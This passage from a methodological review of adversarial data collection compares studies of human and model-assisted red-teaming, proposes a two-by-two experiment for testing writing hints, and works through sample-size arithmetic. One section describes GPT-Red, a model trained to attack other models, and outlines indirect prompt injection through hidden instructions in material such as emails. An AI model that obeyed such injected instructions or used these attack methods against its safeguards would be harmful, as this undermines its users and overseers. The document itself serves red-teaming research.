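It also conflicts with *Models in the Loop*, where a model trained on unassisted adversarial questions scored 58.8 on MRQA and one trained on ordinary questions scored 52.0. Bartolo and colleagues used only 2,000 questions, a stronger target model and stricter validation, and they suggest that adversarial data help most when there is little of it. They also kept failed attempts, but so did Kaushik and colleagues in their random sample, and training on that sample still gave worse results than training on ordinary questions. Nobody has tested which of the remaining differences explains the conflict.

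### Twenty rounds of collection

Kaushik and colleagues collected their adversarial data in a single round. Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round wasn't enough for the benefits to appear, and ran their 20-round experiment partly in response.

The researchers scaled the task down so that a model could improve quickly. Workers saw one of ten paragraphs from old books and wrote ten statements that either followed from it or didn't. One group wrote with no model, one with a fixed model and one with a retrained model. The groups worked in parallel at the same time of day, and nobody could join more than one. The researchers don't describe assigning workers to groups at random, so differences between the workers could account for some of the results.

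Each group wrote 550 statements per round, for a total of 11,000 per group. Validators confirmed 7,684 of the statements written without a model, 7,102 of those written against the fixed model and 6,911 of those written against the retrained model, so the group without a model ended with the most usable data.

Three of the researchers wrote 680 test statements and five outside experts wrote another 320, all without a model. Wallace and colleagues then removed 21 statements that too few crowdworkers had labelled correctly. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained loop was right 84.4% of the time, compared with an average of 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on data from the fixed loop scored between the two, and the differences between all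 three models were statistically significant.

As the first section mentioned, ordinary data were best for the first four rounds. This is hard to reconcile with Bartolo and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial data help most in small amounts. Both could be right, since the tasks and models differ, but an organiser with a small budget can't rely on either.

The gain was also limited to the ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues tried the final models on two existing inference tests that used other texts, and all three scored about the same as the starting model. Neither this experiment nor the other one showed that adversarial writing makes a model generally better on unfamiliar ordinary text.

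Each adversarial statement costs about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial statements better value, because the accuracy of the model trained on ordinary data had levelled off. Their conclusion is reasonable given the curve, but they didn't test it by running the ordinary group for 40 rounds.

Kaushik and colleagues trained each model ten times and Wallace and colleagues five times, which shows how much the results vary by chance in training. But both studies collected the data for each condition only once, so they can't show how much the results depend on who wrote it. A different 121 workers, for example, might have written better or worse statements against the retrained model.

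Neither study tested any hints other than the model's own replies. Wallace and colleagues propose trying generated suggestions and explanations of the model's behaviour next.

### Recent tests with chat models

Newer studies have mostly compared people with automated attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. In one test, the researchers took tasks from a 2025 contest in indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote for the same settings. GPT-Red's attacks had the highest average success rate, well above that of the human attacks.

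Using the same settings for humans and GPT-Red controls for task difficulty. But the humans had presumably targeted 2025 models, and Redwood's experiment showed that old attacks do poorly against newer models. A fair comparison would give new human attackers the same target, time and number of tries as GPT-Red. The researchers say the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general.

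GPT-Red was also compared with an ordinary GPT-5.5 model using the same attack software. This is closer to a proper test of a hint because only the part under study differs.

Among recent studies of people who had help from a language model, the one by Deng and colleagues comes closest, but its design can't measure how much the persona tool helps.

### A two-by-two test of a hint

A sound test would randomly assign people to write with or without access to the hint, because people who choose to use a tool differ from those who don't. For the same reason, it would compare everyone who had access, including those who ignored the hint, with everyone who didn't. People may ask for help mainly when they are stuck, in which case comparing questions written with and without the hint would make a useful hint look harmful.

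The assisted and unassisted groups should get the same paid time. Bartolo and colleagues instead collected 2,000 questions in every setting, which shows how good the questions are but not how much each setting produces in a given time. At their published times, 1,000 hours of writing would yield about 740 confirmed errors without help and 5,390 in the fastest assisted setting. To separate the effect of more data from that of better data, the organiser can train two models for each group, one on everything the group produced and one on a sample of the same size for both groups.

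Validators should see the examples from both groups mixed together, without any drafts, automated verdicts or other traces of the hint.

The organiser then trains one model on each group's data and has new people attack both models, again with and without the hint. They shouldn't be the people who wrote the training data, because those writers have already practised on the task and have favourite tricks. The hints should be computed afresh from whichever model is under attack. This gives four cells:

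| Model trained on | Attacked without hints | Attacked with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted data | How well ordinary collection protects against people working alone | How much the hint helps against a model that has never seen such attacks |
| Hinted data | Whether the protection extends to attacks that people think of themselves | Whether the model resists the tool that produced its training data |

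The bottom right cell is the most flattering to the hint and says the least by itself, because the model may have learned only to recognise the tool's style, as Redwood suspected of its classifier. The bottom left cell would expose this. Suppose attackers need these average times, in minutes, to find a confirmed failure:

| Model trained on | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted data | 40 | 20 |
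| Hinted data, outcome A | 60 | 30 |
| Hinted data, outcome B | 42 | 36 |
| Hinted data, outcome C | 30 | 22 |

In outcome A, the hinted data make the model 1.5 times as hard to attack with or without the tool, which is what an organiser hopes for. In outcome B, attacks with the tool take 1.8 times as long but attacks by hand take hardly any longer, so the model has mostly learned to resist the tool. In outcome C, the hinted data protect less well against people working alone, probably because the hints drew writers away from failures people find by themselves.

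Both groups of attackers should also be timed against the original, untrained model. If they again take 40 and 20 minutes, the unassisted data didn't make the model harder to attack, and the comparison in the table uses a weak baseline. Redwood's timing experiment similarly timed attackers with and without the tool against an early and a late classifier. But the late classifier was trained on hand-written, paraphrased and tool-assisted stories together, so the times don't isolate the effect of the tool-assisted ones.

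Attackers' success also depends on who they are. The human exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000 red-teamers, who ranged from crowdworkers to professionals. If the attackers are too weak to break any of the models, the results look the same in every cell.

Collecting only one dataset per group has the weakness described above. Splitting each group into, say, five teams and training a model on each team's data would show how much results vary between teams with the same kind of help. This takes no extra writing time, but each model has less data.

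### How many examples are enough

Confirmed errors are so rare that small studies can easily mislead. Take the unassisted error rate of 1.86% from *Models in the Loop*, and suppose a hint raises it to 4%. (The study did record a rate of 4.02% with drafts, but from workers who weren't trying to fool a model, so the two figures serve here only as realistic sizes.) The organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent examples needed in each group is approximately:

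n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With the two rates filled in:

n = 7.84 × (0.0183 + 0.0384) / 0.0214² ≈ 970

The organiser would expect about 18 confirmed errors in one group and 39 in the other.

But examples from the same writer aren't independent, since some people are much better at the task than others. If each person writes m examples, and the results of any two examples by the same writer have a correlation of ρ, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 examples per writer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so each group needs about 2,800 examples from about 140 writers. At the median of 61.5 seconds per question, that is about 48 hours of paid writing per group, which is affordable.

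The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot study should check it. The study also needs more examples if some people write far more than others. If the standard deviation of examples per person equals the average of 20, the factor rises to 4.9 and the number of examples required to about 4,750. Workloads in red-teaming can be even more uneven, as they were in Anthropic's dataset.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. The weakest of the fifteen assisted adversarial settings in *Models in the Loop* had an error rate of 2.25%. Distinguishing that from 1.86% would take about 20,800 independent examples per group. Bartolo and colleagues had 2,000, so the difference is about 45 errors against 37, which could easily be due to chance. This objection doesn't apply to the largest differences in the study.

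The two-by-two test needs even more attacks. To detect that hinted data protect more against one kind of attack than the other, the organiser has to compare two differences, each with its own error. For an effect of the same size, this takes about twice as many attacks per cell as comparing two cells, and four times as many in total.

### What to report

Readers can judge such results only if they know what help the participants had. The researchers behind *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* note that the choices behind red-team prompts are rarely documented. For a study that uses hints, a report should disclose at least the following:

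- **The source of the hints.** This means the model and version that produced them, what that model had learned from, and the rule for choosing which hints to show.
- **The price.** The report should give the pay for assisted and unassisted work, any bonus, and whether the bonus depended on validation. Kaushik and colleagues' bonus didn't, which matters for interpreting their results.
- **Uptake.** How many participants saw a hint, asked for one, used it, and kept its wording? Known or suspected use of outside tools belongs here as well.
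- **The instructions.** Participants' instructions should appear in full, with all examples, topic lists and on-screen tips.
- **Discarded attempts.** The report should say how many attempts failed to fool the model, how many the validators rejected, and how many the organiser removed for other reasons, separately for each group. Ideally the organiser would publish the attempts themselves. Kaushik and colleagues could show that successes alone made worse training data only because they had kept the questions that the model got right.
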